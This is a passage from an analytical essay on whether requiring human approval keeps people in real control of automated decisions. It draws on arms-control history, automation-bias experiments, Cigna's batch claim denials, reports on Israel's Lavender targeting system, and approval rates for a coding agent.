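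The other standard is meaningful human control, a term that *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later gave it a theoretical basis with two conditions. First, the process that leads to an act must respond to reasons for and against it. For example, an attack should stop if new evidence shows that the target is a hospital. Second, the person responsible must accept that process as her own.

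Liu and Xu report that the term still has no generally accepted definition and is not part of the laws of war. Diplomats and scholars have been arguing about it for more than a decade, which is some evidence that argument alone won't make a vague idea precise. Under most versions, though, a human should understand the system well enough to predict what it will do, know enough about the target, have time to judge, be able to intervene and be answerable for the result.

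DiNapoli wants people to speak of meaningful human control instead of a human in the loop. He objects that people can set the loop's boundaries wherever they like. Baum and Laux's definition partly answers this objection by requiring its users to specify the process.

His other main complaint is that a human in the loop may contribute nothing. The US Army's C-RAM guns shoot down incoming rockets and shells, and an operator certifies each target. A former operator said this person "just presses the button", at close to the limit of human reaction time. Baum and Laux concede this point.

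DiNapoli's test is whether a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" what a system does. Humans can exercise this control when they design and test the system, operate it or supervise it, and less control at one stage calls for more at another. He compares this balance to that of a father who lets his own child walk ahead in the park because he has spent years teaching her to stop at the road, but keeps a hand ready for the neighbour's child.

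### Forty targets in one click

Suppose software gives an operator a list of forty buildings it has identified as weapons stores. She has twenty minutes, or thirty seconds per building. She reads a one-page summary and approves all forty with one click. The missiles will launch an hour later, and she can cancel any strike until then.

Under Directive 3000.09, the answer depends on what "appropriate" means for these buildings. The missiles may count as semi-autonomous because they attack a group of targets selected by an operator. But the software picked the buildings, and the definition doesn't make clear whether approving a list counts as selecting the targets on it. If the software is separate from the weapon, the directive doesn't cover it.

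Meaningful human control has several definitions, and the answer depends on which one we use. DiNapoli sets out four besides his own, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons; the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; Article 36; and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The judgements in the last column are rough.

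| Definition | Main requirements | Forty buildings in one click |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Arms Control committee | Full awareness of the target area; time to deliberate on the target; a way to abort quickly | Fails: she can't deliberate on forty buildings in twenty minutes |
| Center for a New American Security | Informed, conscious decisions; enough information to ensure the attack is lawful; testing and training | Depends on the summary |
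| Article 36 | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information; timely judgement and a chance to intervene; accountability | Probably fails, unless she can see why the software chose each building |
| Red Cross | Predictability; supervision and the ability to intervene; limits on targets, area and time; enough understanding of the system | Could pass if commanders set narrow limits |
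| DiNapoli | The ability to understand and shape outcomes | Could pass if testing was thorough |

DiNapoli describes a similar case in which an intelligence analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. Her carefully written instructions give her some control over the list. But if the platform's developers didn't understand how it produced its answers, because the design was opaque or the testing poor, he regards that control as an illusion. So whether the operator's click was acceptable could depend on how well the developers understood the platform years earlier.

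He also argues that a human can control a machine without repeating its work, just as a conductor needn't play every instrument. This is fair, but a conductor hears a wrong note at once, whereas an operator may not learn for weeks that one of the targets was a school. DiNapoli accepts that someone supervising a drone swarm may be unable to watch each drone, and thinks she still has control if she can correct the swarm when she sees it going wrong. But that correction would come too late for anyone the swarm had already hit by mistake.

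DiNapoli's definition also shows how practice can loosen a standard. Three of the four other definitions require that a human be able to intervene, but he drops this requirement, partly because many states already use defensive weapons that would fail it. He believes the Pentagon in effect already applies meaningful human control, though disjointedly. If so, adopting the standard would change little about the weapons the Pentagon now uses, although extending it to target-finding software, as he proposes, would close a gap.

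A bare rule of one approval for each target has a different weakness. It would forbid the operator from approving all forty targets with a single click, but she could obey it by clicking forty times in forty seconds without reading anything. Someone applying a standard would see no important difference between the two, and could also distinguish forty radar stations that analysts had studied for months from forty family homes that software had picked overnight from phone records. Most people would probably condemn approving the homes in a batch, and a taboo could begin with such clear cases. But while the army would know which kind of list its operator had approved, outsiders might learn only that a human had approved forty targets.

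## Whether clear prohibitions have lasted longer than vague ones

If a bright line helps a prohibition survive, clear bans should generally have outlasted vague ones. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, looked for such patterns in past attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the New START treaty of 2011. They counted an attempt as a success if it restrained what states did. They included many failures, but they surveyed well-known cases rather than a random sample, and they knew how each attempt had ended when they judged how clear it was.

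They conclude that clarity is essential. Complete bans on a weapon have mostly worked, while rules that allowed it in some circumstances mostly collapsed in wartime. They think success also depends on whether armed forces can obey the rule, whether rivals can see them obeying it, how many countries have to agree, and, most of all, how useful the weapon is.

Some of their own cases fit the conclusion badly. Popes banned the use of crossbows, at least against Christians, in 1097 and 1139. Any soldier could have understood the ban, but within decades of the second decree armies were using crossbows widely. The longest restraint in the survey had hardly any clear line. From 1607 Japan's rulers made gunsmiths move to one city, paid them whether they worked or not, and ordered very few guns. The rulers never outlawed firearms, yet Japan did almost entirely without them for some 250 years, largely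 because it had no serious enemies.

Vague bans have sometimes lasted too. In 1899 governments adopted a vague standard, a ban on weapons that cause "superfluous injury", and Scharre and Lamberth rate the result as mixed but generally successful. A declaration of 1868 was much more exact, banning exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. That weight limit has not held, since armies now regularly fire lighter ones at equipment. But they still rarely use bullets designed to explode inside a person, which the declaration was meant to prevent.

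### Gas, submarines, bombs and lasers

The ban on gas in force in 1914 covered only gas delivered by projectiles. At Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it towards the French and British lines. When the Allies protested, Germany replied that canisters were not projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, however it was delivered. All the major powers had chemical weapons when the Second World War broke out, but they hardly used them against one another. This is Schelling's "no gas" example, and Scharre and Lamberth accept his account of why such a simple limit was easy to find. But they call the protocol helpful but not decisive. By 1939 generals had learned that gas, which had caused under 1 per cent of the deaths in the First World War,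 would make a war more horrible without winning it. They also expected the enemy to retaliate with gas. Japan used it in China, which had none to retaliate with.

In the same years, governments used more complicated rules to try to protect cities from bombing. A convention of 1907 protected only "undefended" towns. Draft rules of 1923 would have let pilots endanger civilians near the front line if the military target was important enough. When war began in September 1939, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily and pointed out that the city had defences.

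Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could hit back. At first both sides attacked only ships. They then added factories, railways and oil plants, although their bombs were too inaccurate to hit these without hitting the people around them. On the night of 24 August 1940, German crews lost their way and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany began the Blitz.

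This is the best historical support for bright lines. The same governments, fighting the same war and fearing retaliation in both cases, kept to the simple limit on gas but not the complicated one on bombing. But the bombing limit was also easier to break by accident. A government could lock its gas in central stores, but it had to trust hundreds of bomber crews to navigate in the dark. Even a clear rule against bombing London or Berlin might not have survived that night.

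Submarine captains had a fairly exact rule to follow. Before sinking a merchant ship, a captain had to give a warning and provide for the safety of the crew. But a submarine on the surface is easy to sink and has no room for another ship's sailors. In the First World War, Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines. Germany ordered its captains to follow the rule at the start of both world wars, and abandoned it both times. The US Navy didn't try to follow it, and ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

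Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a total ban on submarines might have done better. Britain proposed one at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others refused. Their refusal suggests that comparisons between total bans and partial rules are biased, because governments accept total bans most readily on weapons they can do without and insist on exceptions for useful ones. Total bans would then last longer even if clarity made no difference.

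The ban on blinding lasers, agreed in 1995, is another simple limit that has held so far. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, so they gave up little. The limit is also less clear than it looks, because whether a laser is legal depends on what its makers designed it to do. The table roughly compares the four limits.

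| Limit | Clear? | Could forces obey it? | Cheap to accept? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas (1925) | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Mostly, between powers that could retaliate |
| No lasers designed to blind (1995) | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Warn merchant ships and protect their crews | Yes | Hardly | No | No |
| Spare civilians when bombing | No | Hardly | No | No |

The limits that lasted were clear, but they were also easy to obey and required little sacrifice. Four cases are too few to show which of these mattered most, though the submarine rule shows that clarity alone wasn't enough.

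### Simple bans with complicated definitions

Landmines allow a fairer test, since governments tried both kinds of rule on the same weapon. A 1980 agreement let armies use mines but limited where they could lay them. Near a town, for example, they could lay mines only if there was an enemy military target or if they marked the minefield. Many armies ignored the rules, and Scharre and Lamberth report that by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries.

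In 1997, after a campaign by voluntary organisations, 122 governments signed a treaty promising "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. By 2022, 164 states had joined it, and governments had removed or destroyed more than 53 million stockpiled mines. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones, uses the same wording. None of its members had used the weapon by 2022.

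The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions look as simple as "no gas", but Scharre and Lamberth treat them as exceptions to their rule about simplicity because their definitions are complicated. A mine meant for vehicles doesn't count as an anti-personnel mine, even if it has a device that kills anyone who tampers with it. A weapon that scatters explosives isn't a cluster munition if it holds fewer than ten of them and each weighs over four kilograms, aims at a single target and can disable itself. Australia made sure the definition allowed it to keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges. Scharre and Lamberth think that hiding such details in the definitions made the bans stronger, because people could condemn the weapon without first arguing about exceptions.

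This offers some hope for a taboo on machine decisions. Governments could promise that no machine will kill anyone without human approval, and deal with the awkward cases, such as guns that defend ships against missiles, in the definitions. But Scharre and Lamberth warn that this approach works better for existing weapons. Diplomats knew what a cluster bomb was, but they can't predict what kinds of military software will exist in ten years.

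The 1997 treaty probably did better than the 1980 rules partly because it was simpler. It also made members destroy their stockpiles, so they had no mines ready when a war began. And the countries with the strongest reasons to keep mines could stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided they needed mines, and in 2025 they gave notice that they would leave. The plain ban didn't keep them in, but they left openly instead of claiming that their mines were something else. That may be an advantage of a bright line even when it fails, since everyone can see who has crossed it.

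### "No AI" and "no gas"

Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" would be less clear than "no gas" because people disagree about what counts as AI. Armies use AI for tasks ranging from predicting repairs to sorting images. Banning all of it would be like nineteenth-century governments renouncing industrialisation, which would have left it unclear whether a civilian train could carry troops.

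They don't conclude that limits on AI are hopeless. Governments never managed to ban industry, but they did ban some of its products, such as poison gas. Submarines and aircraft were also easy to define, and limits on them failed because of how navies and air forces used them in war. A ban on machines killing without approval would also be specific enough to avoid defining AI. But it would still have to define a decision, a harder problem that credit scores and lists of targets raise.

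Lamberth and Scharre add in a shorter article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, that "simplicity is not always required". The United States and the Soviet Union kept to several treaties with elaborate rules about missiles and launchers. Only two governments had to agree on them, and the treaties limited what each side built in peacetime, not what it used in battle. A welfare office also operates in peacetime, and courts can interpret complicated rules for it. The historical case for simplicity is therefore strongest for rules that enemies must follow during a war.

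Even there, fear of retaliation may matter more than clarity. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties helped by defining what both sides were supposed to refrain from. So clarity and reciprocity may depend on each other, because a government can't answer a breach in kind unless it can recognise one.

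### Legro's test of three interwar norms

Legro's *Which norms matter?* (1997) had already compared the limits on submarines, bombing and gas, and reached a conclusion less favourable to clear prohibitions. Legro judged how robust each norm was before the Second World War by its specificity (how clearly states understood what it required), its durability (how long it had existed and how well it had stood up to violations) and its concordance (how widely governments accepted it).

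Taking the three together, he rated the submarine rules the most robust, the ban on gas next and the limits on bombing the least. This ranking did not match how long they lasted. The submarine rules soon collapsed, the limits on bombing held for some months, and the ban on gas lasted through the war.

Legro found that military culture, or each armed service's beliefs about how it ought to fight, explained the pattern better. German submariners expected to win by sinking merchant ships, so they dropped the rules quickly. The Royal Navy thought mainly of battles between fleets, and its submarines kept to the rules for longer. Britain's air force believed in bombing an enemy's homeland, while Germany's had prepared mostly to support troops on the ground. Few officers anywhere saw gas as part of how they fought, so militaries seldom pressed their governments to use it.

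This is strong evidence that being specific and widely accepted is not enough to make a rule hold. It is weaker evidence that clarity doesn't matter, because Legro compared only three norms in one war, and the submarine rules may have failed because submarine crews could not follow them safely. Culture also doesn't explain everything, since the American navy dropped the restrictions on its first day at war even though its submariners had trained largely to attack warships.

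If his explanation is right, a clear rule about approval may hold no better than the rules for submarines did when an army trains its officers to trust AI software and rewards them for speed. But officers who think that choosing whom to kill is their own job may protect that role even under a vague rule.

### Fourteen days

Embryo researchers have kept to a numerical limit for decades, although no enemy would retaliate if they broke it. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a ban on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and several other countries also adopted it.

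The committee knew that embryos develop continuously, but it set the limit at fourteen days, close to when the primitive streak appears. The streak is a line of cells that marks the beginning of the body's layout. After this stage an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard it as the start of an individual. The committee also wanted a precise limit to reassure the public that research would stop somewhere. An inspector can check whether an embryo has passed fourteen days without having to decide when an individual begins.

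For about 25 years the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took longer experiments off its list of prohibited work and suggested that regulators could consider them case by case in countries where the law and the public supported them. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended raising the legal limit there from 14 days to 28.

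The rule shows that people can draw a line at a partly arbitrary point on a continuum and respect it for decades. But pressure to change it grew soon after it began to limit research, so the long quiet period before 2016 is weak evidence of its strength. Of the two proposed changes, moving the limit to 28 days would keep a bright line, while case-by-case review would replace it with a standard. An office that caps approvals at 30 files a day could face the same choice once its software improved.

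Researchers can now use stem cells to build structures that resemble early embryos. Many of these form without fertilisation, so there is no first day to count from. A rule about approving "decisions" could develop a similar gap if software began to produce the same results in some other form.

### Matching strangers in the laboratory

We can't tell from history what would have happened if the rule against gas had been vaguer, but experimenters can change one thing at a time. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked one group of students to respond however they liked to prompts such as "name a flower" or "write down a boy's name". They paid students in another group for matching the answer of a partner they could not consult. About 9 per cent of the first group wrote "John", compared with half of the second. The share who answered "rose" was about a third in the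 first group and two-thirds in the second. People are apparently good at guessing what will stand out to others, as Schelling had claimed.

In these games neither player cared which answer they agreed on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens when players do care. Two people each chose X or Y and earned money only if they chose the same letter. When a match paid both of them $5, about three-quarters chose X, so two players picked at random would match about 64 per cent of the time (0.76² + 0.24²).

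The experimenters then changed the payments. A match on one letter paid the first player $5 and the second $5.10, and a match on the other letter did the reverse. The rate of matching fell to about 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. With so little at stake, most players seem to have politely chosen the letter that paid their partner more, so they often failed to match. When the differences were larger, players tended to choose the letter that paid themselves more, and still matched less than half the time.

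These results make Schelling's map puzzle less reassuring, because his players had no real land to lose. A line between human and machine decisions would also suit some governments better than others. A country with slow missiles and many officers would lose less by waiting for approval than one that relied on fast, automated defences. Even a line that stands out may not be enough when rivals expect to benefit unequally from it.

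However, the experiments studied how people settle on a line, not whether they keep to it. The players also met only once, played for a few dollars, and couldn't talk, whereas governments can bargain over the unequal burdens and compensate one another.

### Asking the public about nuclear weapons

A line can also be clear without people feeling strongly about crossing it. The survey experiment *Atomic Aversion* tested this in 2013 by giving Americans an invented news story about terrorists building a nuclear weapon in Syria. The president could destroy their laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did.

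Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked survey respondents about a war in which the United States could invade Iran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 48 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill two million civilians, and about 56 per cent when it would kill 100,000. When a conventional air attack would kill the same 100,000, about 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion. Since the number of deaths was the same, the difference of 11 percentage points between the last two figures is a rough measure of the aversion to nuclear weapons themselves.

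In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran similar experiments in Britain, France and Israel as well as the United States. They found that large numbers of people in all four countries would support nuclear strikes when the weapons seemed useful enough.

Many respondents were willing to cross the clearest line in modern warfare, so clarity alone doesn't create a taboo among the public. But these experiments didn't vary the line's clarity, so they can't show whether a vaguer one would have held back fewer people. The respondents weren't the people who would give the order, but their answers suggest that the public could not always be counted on to stop leaders, so the restraint must rest largely with the leaders themselves.

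### Separating clarity from agreement

Clear prohibitions might also last longer because governments already agreed on them. Most governments can ban a weapon in one sentence if they already detest it, but when they disagree, diplomats write "appropriate" or "where feasible" so that everyone can sign. Disagreement would then cause both the vague wording and the later violations, and tightening the wording wouldn't remove it.

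Some scholars define a norm's strength partly by its clarity. *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, a study of how disputes over norms end, counts a norm as stronger when people's shared expectations about it are clearer. This definition is reasonable, but anyone who uses it can't then cite the strength of clear norms as a finding. A fair test has to measure clarity and restraint separately.

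Historians could test whether clarity helps prohibitions last by giving the texts of old weapons prohibitions, with names and dates removed, to readers who don't know what happened next. The readers would rate how easily they could use each text to sort invented cases into allowed and forbidden. Other researchers would rate how useful each weapon looked before the war, how far each side could retaliate, and how many governments supported the limit. If clearer limits still lasted longer among weapons similar in these respects, clarity would probably be part of the reason. The sample would need to include proposals that governments rejected, or it would miss cases in which nobody would accept a clear line.

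For machine decisions, a government could test this directly by randomly assigning welfare offices to one of two rules. The first would require an officer to approve each refusal before it goes out, and the second would require officers to exercise appropriate judgment over refusals. All the offices would use the same software and receive the same updates. After five years, researchers could compare how many claimants had been refused without anyone reading their files. The trial would have to run through at least one staff shortage, because a rule hasn't been tested much if it has always been easy to follow.

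## Whether a person who must approve really decides

In a trial like that, researchers could easily count how often officers approve the software's recommendations. But a high approval rate wouldn't prove that the officers were rubber-stamping, since the software may be right nearly every time.

### Two officers who approve 97 per cent

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, and 50 of them are wrong. One officer reads the files and rejects 30 recommendations, including 25 of the wrong ones. A second officer reads nothing and rejects 30 at random to look diligent. She rejects 3 per cent of the recommendations, so on average she catches 3 per cent of the errors, or 1.5.

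| | Officer who reads | Officer who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 25 of 50 | 1.5 of 50 |
| Right recommendations stopped | 5 of 950 | 28.5 of 950 |

Their manager can't tell them apart without knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in ordinary work often nobody knows. But the manager can slip in files with known errors and count how many each officer stops. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

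The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because the officers will look better than they are if the errors are too obvious. The errors also can't come too often, or the officers will start watching for them. But the manager needs a lot of them, because an officer who catches 10 out of 20 might really have a catch rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

### People who follow wrong advice

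Psychologists call the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output *automation bias*, and studied it long before chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two older reviews. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) drew on research in aviation, medicine and the military, and explained the bias largely by how people divide their attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies mostly of software that advises doctors, and found that relying on it too much could lead people to adopt its mistakes.

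The effect can be large, even among experienced radiologists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

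The same article mentions an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. So part of the problem may be relying on advice from any source, and an official who signs whatever her assistant drafts may be no better placed than one who signs whatever a machine drafts.

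In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee software used by governments. Drawing on the older research, he concluded that people can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore make faulty software look acceptable. He wanted an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the software. That demand is reasonable even if his conclusion about people's abilities is too sweeping.

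*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on *cognitive surrender*, its term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 1,372 participants answered questions that tempt people into a quick mistake. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

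In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The experimenters had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short and confident explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

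The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone answered only 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly, so many of those who followed the wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. People who could use a chatbot set to give wrong answers got 31.5 per cent right, about 14 points lower. They opened the chat on 52.8 per cent of the questions. If the whole drop came from the questions on which they opened it, the wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27 per cent of them.

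That is still a large effect, but an officer's job differs from this task. The participants chose when to ask for help, and probably asked when they were unsure. An officer gets a recommendation on every file, including those she could easily have judged by herself. She is also trained and decides real people's claims, while the participants answered trick questions with little at stake.

Doctors trained in AI can be misled too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one of the two groups, its suggestions contained deliberate, serious errors. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted it, and the group given the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse about the diagnoses. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial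 can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

### Experts who kept their own answers

Other studies found much less deference. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then see an AI system's answer and its sources and revise their own answers if they wished. The share of correct answers rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The advice led the physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to replace 23 right answers with wrong ones.

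Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6 per cent) in which they had started with the right answer and the software gave a wrong one. When they were wrong and the software was right, they took its answer only 64.3 per cent of the time. The physicians were weighing the advice, though not always well.

Two pathology studies reported even lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample. They abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6 per cent of observations.

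These percentages don't measure the same thing.

| Study | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | 79.8% followed wrong advice | Questions on which people asked the chatbot and it was wrong |
| Chanda and colleagues | 35.4% gave up a right answer | Cases in which the physician was right and the software was wrong |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 7% gave up a right judgement | All assessments with AI advice, good or bad |
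| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 0.6% became less accurate | All observations with AI advice, good or bad |

The last two figures depend heavily on how often the software was wrong. If software makes one mistake in a hundred cases, its advice can't spoil more than 1 per cent of cases, even if every reader follows it blindly. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software should care about that share, but to find out whether the pathologist or the software is deciding, we have to look at the cases where the software is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, correct advice corrected 29 wrong judgements, fewer than the 38 correct ones that wrong advice spoiled, so the low rate of 7 per cent doesn't mean that the advice was helping.

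### What helps people notice mistakes

The evidence is mixed on whether giving people more time makes them less likely to defer to an AI that is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some people had 30 seconds for each question and others had as long as they liked. Those who asked the chatbot followed its wrong answers about equally often, 72.3 per cent of the time with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that experts gave up correct judgements about as often whether or not they were hurried, but their estimates were further off under time pressure.

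The time limit had less effect on whether people doubted the chatbot than on what they answered once they did. Among people who rejected its wrong answer, those who were hurried were more likely to give another wrong answer. That is a bigger problem for a welfare officer, who must give the claimant some decision, than for a commander who can decline to strike.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among the others, and followed its correct answers slightly more often. So they were telling good advice from bad, not just becoming more suspicious of all of it. But they still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

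The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Being paid for accuracy is a mild form of accountability, so the result suggests that holding people accountable for their mistakes could help. But an organisation can hold people accountable for the wrong thing. An officer has a reason to approve quickly if her manager counts her files, and another if she has to justify every rejection but no approvals. She also seldom gets the kind of feedback the participants got, because a claimant who was wrongly refused may never complain.

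The officer could also write down her own answer before she sees the machine's. Chanda's physicians did this and resisted wrong advice fairly well, but there was no comparison group that skipped this step. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Doctors diagnosed better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, and doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Answering first may help, but the evidence for this popular idea is limited.

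People can also abandon a first answer that nobody could prove wrong. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people judged two well-known dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and were then given a language model's arguments against their answers. In one dilemma 32 per cent reversed their judgement, and in the other 37 per cent did. These reversals weren't necessarily mistakes, since it is often sensible to change one's mind after hearing an argument. Still, persuasive arguments from a machine might lead a commander to abandon a first judgement about whether a strike is justified.

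Even so, first answers are worth recording because they let an office count how often the advice changed an officer's mind and check whether the change was for the better. Without them, the office cannot tell whether an officer who agrees with the software was persuaded by it or had reached the same view on her own.

Showing people the evidence can backfire. Chanda's physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited source supported a wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source supported the wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive-looking sources at random, so some of those questions may have been harder. But *AI Consilium* also mentions a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and pictures explaining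 the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. An office that adds two lines of reasons to each recommendation may therefore make its officers more willing to approve the bad ones.

Sometimes the best response is to send the file back because neither approving nor rejecting it is safe. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less ready to admit that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy. Adding a third button to the approval screen for "not enough information" would at least make that answer easy to give.

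### Cigna's claim reviews

Outside the laboratory, the clearest record of people approving decisions without examining them comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX. An algorithm checked whether Cigna accepted the test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, but Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

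Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to a company spreadsheet, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody went without care. It also said it was "incorrect" that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

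Unlike an approval rate alone, an average of 1.2 seconds can show whether anyone read the files, because nobody can open and read a patient's file that fast. But the average can't show how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that Cigna twice refused one patient's claim for a $350 blood test before an outside doctor found the test justified. Appeals like his can't supply an error rate because few people make them. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal.

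People wrote the PXDX list, so it isn't clear that real authority had passed to a machine. In 2014 Cigna officials estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. The officials who drew up the list made the real decision, for thousands of patients at once, and the doctors signed the denials. A taboo on machine decisions might not cover a case like this, because the company could truthfully say that humans had decided.

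### Twenty seconds for each target

The reporting on Lavender, a system that Israel's army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza, relies on interviews rather than internal records. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), written for the magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Progressive Hub's *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*.

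According to the passage in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to check its reasons or the raw intelligence. One source said officers were often only a "rubber stamp" and typically spent about 20 seconds on a target, just long enough to make sure the person was male. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) notes that +972 also reported an error rate of 10 per cent. The errors included people who merely shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone number.

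If these figures are right, about 100 of every 1,000 names were wrong, and checking that the target was male would have removed only the women among them. Even a perfect check could have let almost every mistaken identity through. More time would not have helped much unless officers used it to check something else.

The army disputed this account, saying that the system's output was only advisory and that people made the decisions. According to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of a CNN report, the army denied using AI to identify terrorists. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the army's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets are lawful. That statement describes what analysts are supposed to do, while the sources described what they remembered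 doing, so both could be true.

Nobody outside the army has published logs of these reviews. Six anonymous officers are better evidence of a common practice than one, but their accounts can't establish the average time per target or how often analysts rejected a target. The reports are still good reason to suspect that the approvals carried little real authority.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

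The best figures on approval at work come from programming, where the stakes are usually much lower. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its original default mode, it asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests, the same rate as the two officers in the example.

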